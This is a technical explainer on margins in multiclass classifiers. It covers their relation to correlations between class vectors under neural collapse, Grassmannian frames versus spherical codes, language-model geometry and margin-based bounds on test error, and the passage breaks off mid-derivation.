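# Margin and correlation in classification, and what margins say about test error

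## What are a feature vector, a class vector and a margin?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers compute a score for every class and predict the class with the highest score. The margin on a labelled example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the scores could change considerably without changing the prediction. Theorists study margins because they can compute them from the training data alone and, under some conditions, use them to bound how often the classifier will err on new data. The scores are usually inner products of two vectors, which relates margins to correlation.

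CIFAR-10 is a standard test case. It contains 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses it to introduce the problem of learning from examples, and many experiments on margins use it too.

### From an input to a score

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The earlier layers, together called the feature extractor, turn an input x into a list of d numbers, the feature vector z. The last layer, the linear head, holds another list of d numbers for each class c, the class vector M_c. The score of class c is the inner product of the two lists:

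⟨M_c, z⟩ = M_c,1 · z_1 + M_c,2 · z_2 + … + M_c,d · z_d

*A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses classifiers of exactly this form. Practitioners call the scores logits. Many heads also add a constant to each score, but the form stays the same if a 1 is appended to every feature vector, because each constant then becomes one more entry of its class vector.

Classifiers with one vector per class are older than today's neural networks. *Ultraconservative Online Algorithms for Multiclass Problems* (Crammer and Singer, 2003) studied classifiers that keep a prototype vector for each class and give an input the label of the most similar prototype. Features can also be chosen by hand. The starting example in *CS229 Lecture Notes* (Ng and Ma, 2019) maps the living area x of a house to the four numbers 1, x, x² and x³, so that a linear function of the features is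 a cubic function of the area. Those features are fixed before fitting begins, whereas a neural network learns its features from the same examples that train its head. This difference matters a good deal for what one can prove.

Only the differences between class vectors, M_i − M_j for classes i and j, affect the prediction. Adding the same vector to every M_c changes all scores on a given input by the same amount. The predicted class and the margin therefore stay the same, as Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (2016) point out in *A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*.

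### Correlation, in two senses

The inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. When both vectors have length one, the inner product is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. Gao and colleagues call this quantity the "correlation", a term from frame theory, a branch of mathematics that studies arrangements of vectors. They also use the term for class vectors that share a length other than one.

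Statisticians mean something else. The Pearson correlation of two lists of numbers is also a cosine, but one takes it after subtracting from each list its own average. The two can disagree badly. Take z = (0.8, 0.6) and the class vector (1, 0). Both have length one, and their inner product and cosine are 0.8. Subtracting the averages leaves (0.1, −0.1) and (0.5, −0.5), which point in the same direction, so the Pearson correlation is 1. (With only two entries per list it is always 1 or −1, if it exists at all.)

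The literature on margins uses "correlation" in both senses. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) uses the statistical sense when it reports that a margin-based measure correlates with how well networks perform across a collection of networks. Below, "correlation" means the inner product unless stated otherwise.

### Margins for two classes and for many

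With two classes, a single weight vector w is enough, and the labels are y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, where x can be a raw input or a feature vector. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) defines the margin on an example as y⟨w, x⟩, with w of length one. Multiplying by y makes the margin positive whenever the prediction is right. For a w of any length, Ng and Ma call the same product, with any constant term added to ⟨w, x⟩, the functional margin.

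With more classes, the usual definition is

margin(z, y) = ⟨M_y, z⟩ − max over c ≠ y of ⟨M_c, z⟩

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) use this form in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, and Crammer and Singer (2001) had already started from a generalised margin of this kind in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*. Doğan and colleagues also discuss "absolute" margins, which use each class's score separately instead of comparing scores. If all the scores are negative, the absolute margin for the correct class is negative even when the prediction is right, which is a fair reason to prefer differences. Doğan and colleagues also multiply the difference by one half, so that with two classes and M_2 = −M_1 the result equals the binary margin. This choice is often why margins in different papers differ by a factor of two.

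Gao and colleagues use a margin for each pair of classes. Suppose that the head classifies every training example correctly. The pairwise margin γ_ij is the smallest value, over all training examples of classes i and j, of the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Ten classes give 45 pairwise margins, and the smallest of these is also the smallest multi-class margin in the training set. The pairwise margins give more detail than this single number. For example, the margin can be small for cats and dogs but large for ships and frogs.

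### Distance to the boundary

A margin in units of score is not yet a distance. The boundary between classes i and j consists of the points where their scores tie. Ng and Ma derive the distance for two classes as follows. Start at a point x on the positive side and walk straight towards the boundary, that is, against the direction of w. After a distance γ you stand at x − γw/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If this point lies on the boundary, its score is zero, so ⟨w, x⟩ − γ‖w‖ = 0 and

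γ = ⟨w, x⟩ / ‖w‖

Multiplying this by y gives the geometric margin, which is negative for misclassified points. For a linear head, M_i − M_j replaces w, so the distance from z to the boundary is the score difference divided by ‖M_i − M_j‖.

In the earlier example, the feature vector is z = (0.8, 0.6). With class vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so if the first class is correct, the margin is 0.2. The difference of the class vectors is (1, −1), which has length √2, so the distance from z to the boundary is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.14. The boundary is the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, and the nearest point on it is (0.7, 0.7), which is also about 0.14 from z.

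That distance is measured in feature space. Guo and Zhang (2021), in *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, start instead from the smallest change to the *input* that flips the prediction. For a linear classifier of raw inputs this gives the same formula as before, but for a deep network nobody has a practical exact formula, because the boundary in input space is curved. Jiang and colleagues approximate the distance at any chosen layer by dividing the score difference by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. At the input to a linear head, the gradient of ⟨M_c, z⟩ is M_c, so the approximation is exact. The layers between the input and the features stretch some directions and shrink others, so a wide margin in feature space need not mean a wide margin in input space.

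### Why raw margins cannot be compared

Multiplying both class vectors in the example by ten raises the margin from 0.2 to 2 without changing any prediction. Lengthening the feature vector tenfold has the same effect on the margin, but it also changes the distance.

| Change | Scores | Margin | Distance to boundary | Margin divided by both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
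| Class vectors times ten | 8 and 6 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Feature vector times ten | 8 and 6 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.2 |

The last column shows a simple normalised margin, which is the margin divided by the length of the feature vector and by the common length of the class vectors. Apart from the prediction, it is the only column that neither change affects. Scale does affect the training loss. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The original scores give the correct class a probability of 55%, and the enlarged ones give 88%. A network can therefore lower its loss on examples it already gets right just by making its weights larger.

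In a deep network, the margin depends on the scale of the weights in every layer. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) considers networks of L layers that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If such a network has no constant terms, doubling the weights of every layer multiplies the margin by 2 to the power L, or 1,024 for ten layers. Rescaling weights can also change geometric margins. Jiang and colleagues note that multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant changes the distances measured between the two layers, even though the network still computes the same function.

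The remedy is to divide the margin by something that grows at the same rate. Farhang and colleagues divide by a measure of the weights and a measure of the input, and they require little of either measure beyond correct scaling, so many choices are possible. Their simpler version multiplies together the Frobenius norms of the layers (the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Their other version follows Bartlett and colleagues and uses spectral norms (the spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector). Jiang and colleagues instead divide by the spread of the feature vectors. All of these divisors scale correctly, but two networks may well rank differently under different divisors, so a normalised margin means little unless the reader knows which divisor was used.

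Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep network for images, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The raw margins of the two networks looked similar. When the margins were normalised by dividing them by the spectral measure, those from the random labels were visibly closer to zero.

### The smallest margin, the distribution and the margin loss

A training set of n examples yields n margins. The oldest way to summarise them is by the smallest, and support vector machines, in their basic form, choose the boundary that makes this smallest distance as large as possible. But a single mislabelled image can determine the smallest margin. Jiang and colleagues call it brittle for this reason, and instead summarise the margin distribution, meaning all the margins together, with a few statistics such as the median and quartiles.

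The margin loss lies between these two. At a threshold γ, it is the fraction of training examples whose margin is at most γ. If five examples have margins −0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the margin loss at threshold 0 is 1/5, which is the share of mistakes. At threshold 0.2 it is 3/5, because two more examples are classified correctly but have margins of at most 0.2. Raising the threshold never lowers the loss, and plotting the loss against the threshold shows the whole distribution of margins. Larsen and Schalburg state their results in terms of the margin loss, for inputs of length at most one. If the inputs can be as long as R, γ is again normalised, to γ/R.

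### Training error, test error and the gap

The training error is the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The true risk, as Sterkenburg and colleagues call it, is the probability of a mistake on a new example from the same source. It matters more than the training error, but computing it requires knowing the source. In practice, people estimate it with the test error, which is the fraction of mistakes on labelled examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between test and training error. Papers use different terms for these quantities. Guo and Zhang use "generalisation error" for the gap, while Doğan and colleagues use it for the true risk. Bartlett and colleagues call the gap "excess risk".

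Margins matter for large networks because the training error of such networks is not a reliable guide to their test error. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10 until they fitted the training images perfectly. A version of Inception, a network designed for images, classified 89.31% of the test images correctly when training included randomly cropped copies of the images, and 85.75% without them. A plainer network with three hidden layers reached 52.39%. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, Inception still fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Test error therefore ranged from under 11% to just over 90% across four trained networks with zero training error.

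Training also commonly reaches zero error, and standard practice continues well past that point, into what *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) named the terminal phase. Training error then cannot distinguish models that will do well on new data from those that will not. Margins, which are computed from the training data and the weights, might distinguish them, because margins still vary once training error is zero. Intuitively, if a training example lies far from the boundary, a new example that resembles it will probably fall on the same side.

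Jiang and colleagues first compare three networks whose training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100% and whose test accuracy was 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The networks with higher test accuracy had normalised margins further from zero. Three networks are a very small sample, though, and the least accurate one on the test images was trained on data in which a fifth of the labels were corrupted, so its small margins may reflect the bad labels as much as any general relation between margins and test error.

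## In what sense is margin the counterpart of correlation?

For a single example, the margin is the correlation of the feature vector with its own class vector, minus its largest correlation with any other class vector. In the earlier example, these correlations were 0.8 and 0.6, which gave a margin of 0.2. A high correlation with the right class vector does not guarantee a large margin. Correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 would give a margin of 1, even though the feature vector would be less correlated with its own class vector.

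Gao and colleagues make a stronger claim about the correlation between two class vectors. Once a network reaches a state known as neural collapse, this correlation and the pairwise margin of the two classes add up to a constant, so either one determines the other.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in their 2020 paper on the terminal phase of training. As training continued past zero error, the features and class vectors of their networks settled into a regular pattern with four properties:

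- The feature vectors of each class move towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means line up with the class vectors.
- The class vectors approach a simplex arrangement, in which all have the same length and every pair forms the same angle, as wide as possible.
- The head ends up assigning each input to the class whose mean is nearest.

Gao and colleagues use a strict form of the second property, in which each feature vector becomes equal to its class vector in both direction and length. The original form first subtracts the average of all class means and allows a common scale factor. The fourth property follows from the others. The squared distance from z to M_c is ‖z‖² + ‖M_c‖² − 2⟨M_c, z⟩. If all class vectors are equally long, only the last term depends on the class, so the class with the highest score is the one whose vector is nearest to z.

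Most proofs that collapse is optimal use the unconstrained features model, which drops the earlier layers of the network and treats every feature vector as a variable that can be chosen freely. This is a drastic simplification, but Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) give it some support in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that the best solutions of regularised training for ResNets and transformers are close to collapse, and get closer as the number of layers grows. They measure closeness in several ways, including the variation within classes divided by the variation between class means, and one minus the average cosine between a feature vector and its class vector. Both are zero at full collapse.

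The proof assumes equally many examples in every class, and it describes the best solution, which training may not find. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), standard supervised training rarely reaches full collapse. The best solution also depends on the loss function. Súkeník and colleagues show that with squared error and no constant terms in the head, the best class vectors are at right angles to one another instead of forming a simplex.

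### Deriving the identity

Suppose that collapse is complete in the strict sense, so that every feature vector of class c equals M_c, and that every class vector has length ρ. An example of class i then has these scores:

score of class i: ⟨M_i, M_i⟩ = ρ²

score of class j: ⟨M_j, M_i⟩

The difference is ρ² − ⟨M_i, M_j⟩. An example of class j gives the same difference with the roles exchanged. All examples of a class share one feature vector, so no training example of either class has a smaller difference, and the pairwise margin is

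γ_ij = ρ² − ⟨M_i, M_j⟩

This is Gao and colleagues' identity, which they write as γ_ij + ⟨M_i, M_j⟩ = ρ². Their definition allows γ_ij to be any positive number that every score difference equals or exceeds. The identity holds only for the largest such number, which is the pairwise margin defined earlier.

If θ is the angle between the two class vectors, the identity becomes γ_ij = ρ²(1 − cos θ). Dividing by ρ² gives a normalised margin that depends only on the angle. It is 0.5 at 60 degrees, 1 at 90 degrees and 2 at 180 degrees.

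The geometric version, the distance to the boundary, is again the margin divided by ‖M_i − M_j‖. The square of that length is

‖M_i − M_j‖² = ρ² + ρ² − 2⟨M_i, M_j⟩ = 2γ_ij

so the distance is γ_ij / √(2γ_ij), or

√(γ_ij / 2) = √((ρ² − ⟨M_i, M_j⟩) / 2)

This margin is half the distance between the two class vectors, because the boundary passes through their midpoint when they have equal lengths. It is 0.71 for unit vectors at right angles and 1 for opposite unit vectors.

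### When collapse is incomplete or lengths differ

Real feature vectors scatter. Write the feature vector of an example of class i as M_i + e, where e is its deviation from the class vector. Its score difference is then

ρ² − ⟨M_i, M_j⟩ + ⟨M_i − M_j, e⟩

The last term can raise or lower the margin by as much as ‖M_i − M_j‖ times the length of e. In the earlier example, the class vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have correlation 0, so the margin would be 1 if e were zero. The actual feature vector, (0.8, 0.6), differs from (1, 0) by e = (−0.2, 0.6). This makes the last term −0.8 and the margin 0.2, as found before.

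If the class mean still equals the class vector, the deviations average to zero, and so do their contributions. At least one example therefore has a contribution of zero or less. Because the pairwise margin is the smallest difference, the identity then gives an upper limit on it. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) draws this situation for three classes in the plane. The class means are already near the corners of a triangle, but the examples are spread out around them, and those closest to the boundary determine the margin.

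Unequal lengths can make the margin negative. If every feature vector equals its class vector but M_i and M_j have lengths r_i and r_j, the smaller of r_i² and r_j² replaces ρ². Let M_1 = (1, 0) and M_2 = (2, 2), which are 45 degrees apart. An example of class 1 at (1, 0) scores 1 for its own class and 2 for the other, so the head misclassifies it even though its feature vector equals its class vector. A common scale factor doesn't cause this problem. If all features have length a, all class vectors have length b and the directions match, the margin is ab(1 − cos θ), which is never negative.

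Unequal lengths do occur. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023), Jiang, Qu and colleagues (not the Jiang group that studied margin distributions) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on 30 classes with only two feature dimensions. In one run with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, the class vectors pointed the same way as the class means, but the lengths varied from class to class and the directions were unevenly spaced. When they forced all features and class vectors to have length one, the directions were evenly spaced and the features matched the class vectors. They saw the same contrast in the unconstrained features model, so a lack of flexibility in the network does not explain it.

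This bears on the proof by Gao and colleagues, which uses weight decay. The proof shows that features converge to their class vectors, then assumes a common length for all classes. It reaches the final arrangement only in the limit where weight decay vanishes and ρ grows without bound. A result at ordinary strengths of weight decay therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it does mean that one should check the lengths before using the identity on a trained network. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) makes the general point, in its survey of earlier work, that the arrangement depends on the constraints or regularisation, the model of the features and the number of examples in each class.

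### Large margins require small correlations

With equal lengths and full collapse, the smallest margin over all pairs is

smallest γ_ij = ρ² − largest ⟨M_i, M_j⟩

Maximizing the smallest margin is therefore the same problem as minimizing the largest correlation between class vectors. The correlations are compared with their signs included, so −1 is the smallest possible correlation and gives the widest margin.

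Cross-entropy pushes a network in this direction. Let p be the smallest margin in a training set of N examples and C classes. The total loss is at least the loss caused by the worst pair alone, and at most what it would be if every example had margin p against every rival. Gao and colleagues write this as

log(1 + e^(−p)) ≤ loss ≤ N · log(1 + (C − 1)e^(−p))

The loss can approach zero only if p grows without limit. As the vectors lengthen, the loss depends increasingly on the smallest margin, so the directions that minimise the loss approach those that maximise that margin. At any fixed length, the other margins still affect the loss.

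A problem from communication engineering shows why separation could matter for new examples. Suppose a sender transmits a class vector M_c, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction disturbs it, and the receiver picks the nearest class vector. Gao and colleagues show that for small σ the probability of error depends mainly on the smallest distance between two class vectors. If d is half that distance, which is the geometric margin derived above, the probability falls off roughly as exp(−d²/(2σ²)). If a classifier's new examples scattered around the class vectors in this way, its test error would depend mainly on its smallest geometric margin. Neural collapse does not guarantee such scatter, because it describes only the training examples.

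### Four classes in three dimensions and in two

How small the largest correlation can be depends on the number of dimensions. The squared length of the sum of C unit vectors equals C plus C(C − 1) times the average correlation between two different vectors. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average correlation is at least −1/(C − 1), so the largest is too. The largest correlation equals −1/(C − 1) when all the correlations are equal and the vectors sum to zero. This is the simplex arrangement, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) defines by its inner products, 1 for a vector with itself and −1/(C − 1) for any two different vectors.

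In three dimensions, four class vectors can point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron:

(1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, −1)/√3, (−1, 1, −1)/√3, (−1, −1, 1)/√3

In a simplex with four classes, every correlation is −1/3 and every pairwise margin is 4/3. In general, the simplex gives a margin of C/(C − 1) for C classes, which is 2 for two classes, 1.11 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred. With many classes, the margin is barely larger than the margin of 1 given by vectors at right angles.

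A simplex of C vectors needs at least C − 1 dimensions, so four class vectors in a plane cannot form one. The best arrangement is a square, with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Neighbours have correlation 0 and margin 1, and opposite vectors have correlation −1 and margin 2. No arrangement has a smallest margin above 1, because two of any four directions in a plane are at most 90 degrees apart. Unlike the simplex, the square gives some pairs of classes a larger margin than others, so it can matter which class gets which vector.

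The average correlation also doesn't distinguish the square from the tetrahedron. Four of the square's pairs have correlation 0 and two have −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for the tetrahedron. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if C vectors have equal lengths and sum to zero, their average cosine must be −1/(C − 1), whatever their arrangement. Studies of collapse usually subtract the average vector from each vector, which makes the sum zero. Researchers have taken this average cosine as evidence of a simplex, and Abrahao withdraws such a claim from an earlier version of the same work. Evidence for a simplex has to come from the spread of the cosines around their average.

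### Is the optimal arrangement a Grassmannian frame?

Gao and colleagues call the arrangement whose largest correlation is as small as possible a Grassmannian frame. The name comes from Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, who were looking for sets of vectors that resemble a set of perpendicular axes as closely as possible. A Grassmannian frame minimises the largest *absolute* correlation |⟨M_i, M_j⟩| among all sets of the same number of unit vectors. Gao and colleagues repeat this definition, but their theorem minimises the largest signed correlation. The absolute version is about packing lines through the origin, so it treats opposite vectors as identical, although for a classifier they are as different as two class vectors can be.

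The four-class examples show how much this matters. The margins below assume that features equal their class vectors.

| Four unit class vectors | Correlations | Largest absolute correlation | Largest signed correlation | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| Tetrahedron with one vector reversed | −0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Square in a plane | 0 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
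| Four directions in a plane, 45 degrees apart | 0.71, 0 and −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

In the plane, the square is the best arrangement of four vectors for margins and the worst possible one by the absolute criterion. *Grassmannian Fusion Frames* (2010) gives this square as an example of vectors that do not form a Grassmannian frame. The four directions 45 degrees apart do form one, but their smallest margin is only 0.29. Reversing some of them still leaves two vectors 45 degrees apart, because four vectors in the plane can all be at least 90 degrees apart only if they form a square, which uses both ends of the same line. Gao and colleagues remark that four vectors in the plane resemble "a cross", which describes the square and so fits their theorem but not their definition.

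For the absolute criterion there is a well-known lower limit, the Welch bound. For C unit vectors in d dimensions, with C at least d,

largest |⟨M_i, M_j⟩| ≥ √((C − d) / (d(C − 1)))

Strohmer and Heath derive the bound from the table of all inner products between the vectors. The squares of its entries must add up to at least C²/d. The C entries on the diagonal contribute C, and each of the other C(C − 1) entries contributes at most the square of the largest correlation. Solving for that correlation gives the bound. Equality holds only for an equiangular tight frame. "Equiangular" means all the absolute correlations are the same, and "tight" means the vectors cover all directions evenly, so that the sum of their squared correlations with a unit vector is the same for every unit vector. For real vectors, equality also requires C to be at most d(d + 1)/2.

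Four vectors in three dimensions reach the bound, which is then 1/3. In the plane, the bound for four vectors is 0.58, but the best achievable value is 0.71 because four exceeds the limit of three. Even some numbers of vectors within the limit cannot reach the bound. For five vectors in three dimensions, the bound is 1/√6 ≈ 0.41, but Strohmer and Heath report a true optimum of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Those five vectors would make poor class vectors. Their correlations are all 0.45 or −0.45, and five vectors cannot all have pairwise correlations below −1/4, so at least one pair has a correlation of 0.45 and a margin of 0.55. By comparison, five of the six vectors along the positive and negative axes have a smallest margin of 1.

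When C = d + 1, the simplex is optimal under both criteria. Its correlations are −1/d, which meets the Welch bound of 1/d in absolute value. But the absolute criterion also allows arrangements with smaller margins. *Correlation Minimizing Frames in Small Dimensions* (2015) shows that the optimal set of four vectors in three dimensions is unique up to equivalence, but reversing one vector of a tetrahedron keeps the absolute correlations the same and halves the smallest margin.

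When there are more dimensions than classes, as is usual in image classification, the criteria disagree again. Ten vectors in 512 dimensions can all be orthogonal to each other, which makes their largest absolute correlation 0. A simplex of ten vectors has an absolute correlation of 1/9, so it is not a Grassmannian frame by the paper's own definition, yet its margins are 1.11, compared with 1 for the orthogonal vectors. The identity and the theorem about signed correlations hold whether or not the vectors are called a Grassmannian frame. They describe what is usually called a spherical code, a set of points on a sphere whose largest signed correlation is as small as possible. Results about Grassmannian frames, including the Welch bound, do not carry over to margins without a check on the signs.

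### More classes than dimensions

Once C exceeds d + 1, no simplex fits. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older result by Rankin for this case. If C is at least d + 2, the largest signed correlation between any two of C unit vectors cannot be negative, and it can be zero exactly when C is at most 2d. Any C of the 2d points at plus and minus one on each axis, which together form an orthoplex, achieve zero. The best possible smallest margin is therefore the same for every C from d + 2 to 2d. In ten dimensions, it is 1.1 for 11 classes, exactly 1 for 12 to 20 classes, and below 1 for more than 20.

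Separation can reasonably be defined in two ways. One is the one-vs-one criterion, which maximises the smallest distance between any two class vectors and is known as the Tammes problem. For unit vectors the squared distance is 2 − 2⟨M_i, M_j⟩, so maximising the smallest distance is the same as minimising the largest inner product, and the solution is a spherical code. Under collapse, this solution maximises the smallest margin.

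Jiang and colleagues instead use a one-vs-rest criterion, the distance from each class vector to the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors. A softmax code is an arrangement of class vectors that maximises the smallest of these distances. The hull is relevant because a feature vector must score higher with its own class vector than with all the others at once. For fixed class vectors, the best direction for the features of class k runs from the nearest point of the other classes' hull to M_k, and the margin along it equals the distance between those two points.

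In the square, the hull of the other three vectors is a triangle whose nearest point to (1, 0) is the origin, so the distance is 1 and the best direction is (1, 0). In the tetrahedron, the nearest point is −M_k/3 and the distance is 4/3. Both distances match the margins found earlier. For two class vectors at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best unit feature vector for the first class is (1, −1)/√2. Its margin is 1.41, whereas a feature vector equal to the class vector has a margin of 1. The identity assumes that features match their class vectors, but the best features need not do so when the class vectors are badly placed.

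Jiang and colleagues prove that the best-placed class vectors lead to matching features exactly when the Tammes problem and the softmax code have the same solutions, provided that neither has "rattlers". A rattler is a vector that lies further from all the others than the smallest distance in the arrangement, so it can move without making the arrangement worse. Among 182 combinations of dimension and number of points for which the Tammes solution is known, 31 have rattlers. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the Tammes problem and the softmax code agree in two dimensions and whenever C is at most d + 1, and conjecture that they always agree. Alcala and colleagues have since proved the conjecture for C from d + 2 to 2d, and shown that the optimal features equal their class vectors in that range. For more classes, it is still not known in general whether the two criteria agree or whether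 the identity describes the optimum.

### A test with 100 classes in ten dimensions

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small images in 100 classes. They narrowed the feature vector to ten dimensions, kept all features and class vectors at length one, and divided the scores by a constant τ, the temperature, before computing the loss. No formula is available for the best arrangement of 100 vectors in ten dimensions, so they estimated it numerically and compared it with the trained network's class vectors.

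The variation within classes shrank towards zero relative to the variation between them, and the class vectors came to match the class means. The smallest one-vs-rest distance approached the numerical optimum only at fairly low temperatures, which were also necessary for high test accuracy. In another experiment, with the faces of 10,000 people and 512 feature dimensions, this distance at the end of training rose steadily as the temperature fell.

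A low temperature makes training concentrate on the closest rival class, and hence on the smallest margin. A rival whose score is g below the correct one adds e^(−g/τ) to the sum inside the logarithm of that example's loss. If two rivals have gaps of 0.5 and 1, the closer one counts 1.6 times as much as the other at τ = 1 and about 150 times as much at τ = 0.1. Dividing scores by τ has the same effect as giving features and class vectors the length 1/√τ, so the zero-temperature limit in this paper is the same as the infinite-ρ limit in Gao and colleagues' paper.

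Codes that maximise the smallest margin can still differ in cross-entropy loss. Alcala and colleagues compare arrangements of six classes in four dimensions. One is a tetrahedron with a pair of opposite vectors at right angles to it. Another is two triangles in perpendicular planes. Both have a smallest margin of 1, but the first has eight pairs of classes at that margin and the second has nine. Cross-entropy is lower for the first kind of arrangement at sufficiently low temperatures, and lower for the more even two-triangle arrangement at high ones. The comparison covers only codes that maximise the smallest margin, so at high temperatures some other arrangement might have a lower loss than either.

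Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of feature dimensions of a larger network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Test accuracy fell slowly as they removed dimensions and closely followed the best achievable one-vs-rest distance. This fits the idea that separation helps on new data, but the evidence is weak because fewer dimensions also leave the network less room to represent the images. The temperature experiment has a similar weakness, because the temperature changes the whole course of training along with the final margins.

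### Language models

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is a classifier with one class per token in its vocabulary, and there are usually far more tokens than feature dimensions. Language data doesn't meet the conditions under which the class vectors of such a classifier would be expected to approach a spherical code. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes that the simplex result assumes equally frequent classes and enough dimensions. In language, some tokens are far more common than others, and the same context can have several continuations. The paper builds on work in which the arrangement of word and context vectors depends on which words follow which contexts in the data. Words with related uses then share directions instead of spreading out as far as possible.

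Abrahao measured how far 14 language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, are from collapse. The method groups feature vectors by the token that actually comes next and measures how much of their total variance is within groups. Under full collapse, this share would be zero. It was 79% to 91% in 13 of the models and 69% in the remaining one, whose geometry was degenerate in other ways. Larger models were not consistently closer to collapse.

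Abrahao argues that this variation carries information the model needs. Two contexts may both continue with "bank" but differ in which other words were likely, and a model that gave them the same feature vector would have to predict the same probabilities for both. For two words in a category, Abrahao proves a lower limit on the variation, proportional to how much the context reveals about the choice between them. The optimality proof of Súkeník and colleagues also covers transformers, the architecture of these models, but for cross-entropy it assumes that identical contexts always have the same next token, which is not true of natural language.

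This means that the deviation e in the formula for incomplete collapse is a major part of the feature vector, so we can infer little about a language model's margins on particular examples from the correlations between its class vectors. Many of those margins must be negative, because when one context has two different continuations in the training data, the model can rank only one of them first.

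## How does a margin limit test error when the features are fixed?

We need a probabilistic argument to relate margins on training examples to errors on new ones. The argument is simplest when the features are fixed, meaning that they were chosen without using the training examples or their labels. Such features can be designed by hand or taken from a network trained on other data. Training then only has to find a linear classifier that uses them.

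Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, feature vectors z of length at most R, and a weight vector w of length at most one. Choose a threshold γ in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every such w satisfies

true risk ≤ margin loss at γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The constants are those in *Lecture-13*, course notes from the Indian Institute of Science. For a linear head with two classes, w is M_1 − M_2 scaled to length one, and y⟨w, z⟩ is the geometric margin.

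### Why a perfect fit proves little

If someone picked w before seeing the examples, the training error would be a fair estimate of the true risk. The last term of the bound would cover the chance variation in which examples were drawn, and it is only 0.55 percentage points for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. But training picks w to fit these examples, and with enough dimensions some w fits them however they are labeled.

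Suppose the n feature vectors have length one and are all at right angles to each other. Then

w = (y_1 z_1 + y_2 z_2 + … + y_n z_n)/√n

has length one and a margin of exactly 1/√n on every example, whatever the labels are. So zero training error tells us nothing here. The margin does tell us something, because no w of length one can have a larger smallest margin on these examples: its squared correlations with n perpendicular unit vectors add up to at most 1. For 50,000 examples, 1/√n is about 0.0045. The proof below extends this observation to feature vectors in any arrangement. Random labels allow margins of about R/√n at best, so much larger margins are evidence that the classifier has found a real pattern.

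### From counting mistakes to a ramp

The proof first replaces the mistake count with the ramp loss, a smoother function of the margin. The mistake count jumps from 1 to 0 at a margin of zero, so a tiny change in w can change it by 1. The ramp loss is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at γ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. It is at least the mistake count and at most the margin loss. For the five margins used earlier (−0.1, 0.05, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6) and γ = 0.2, the training error is 0.2, the average ramp loss is (1 + 0.75)/5 = 0.35, and the margin loss is 0.6.

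We therefore only need to bound the gap between the expected ramp loss on a new example and the average ramp loss on the training set. Since training could pick any w, we have to bound the largest gap over all w. *Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2025) derives such a bound as follows.

Imagine a second sample of n examples from the same source, known as a ghost sample, and use its average loss in place of the expected loss. This can only increase the expected largest gap, because w can now exploit the accidents of both samples. Swapping the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example changes nothing about how likely the two samples are. One can therefore multiply each difference in loss by a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, without changing the expectation. Splitting the result into one part for each sample gives

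expected largest gap ≤ 2 × expected maximum over w of (1/n) Σ σ_i · ramp loss of w on example i

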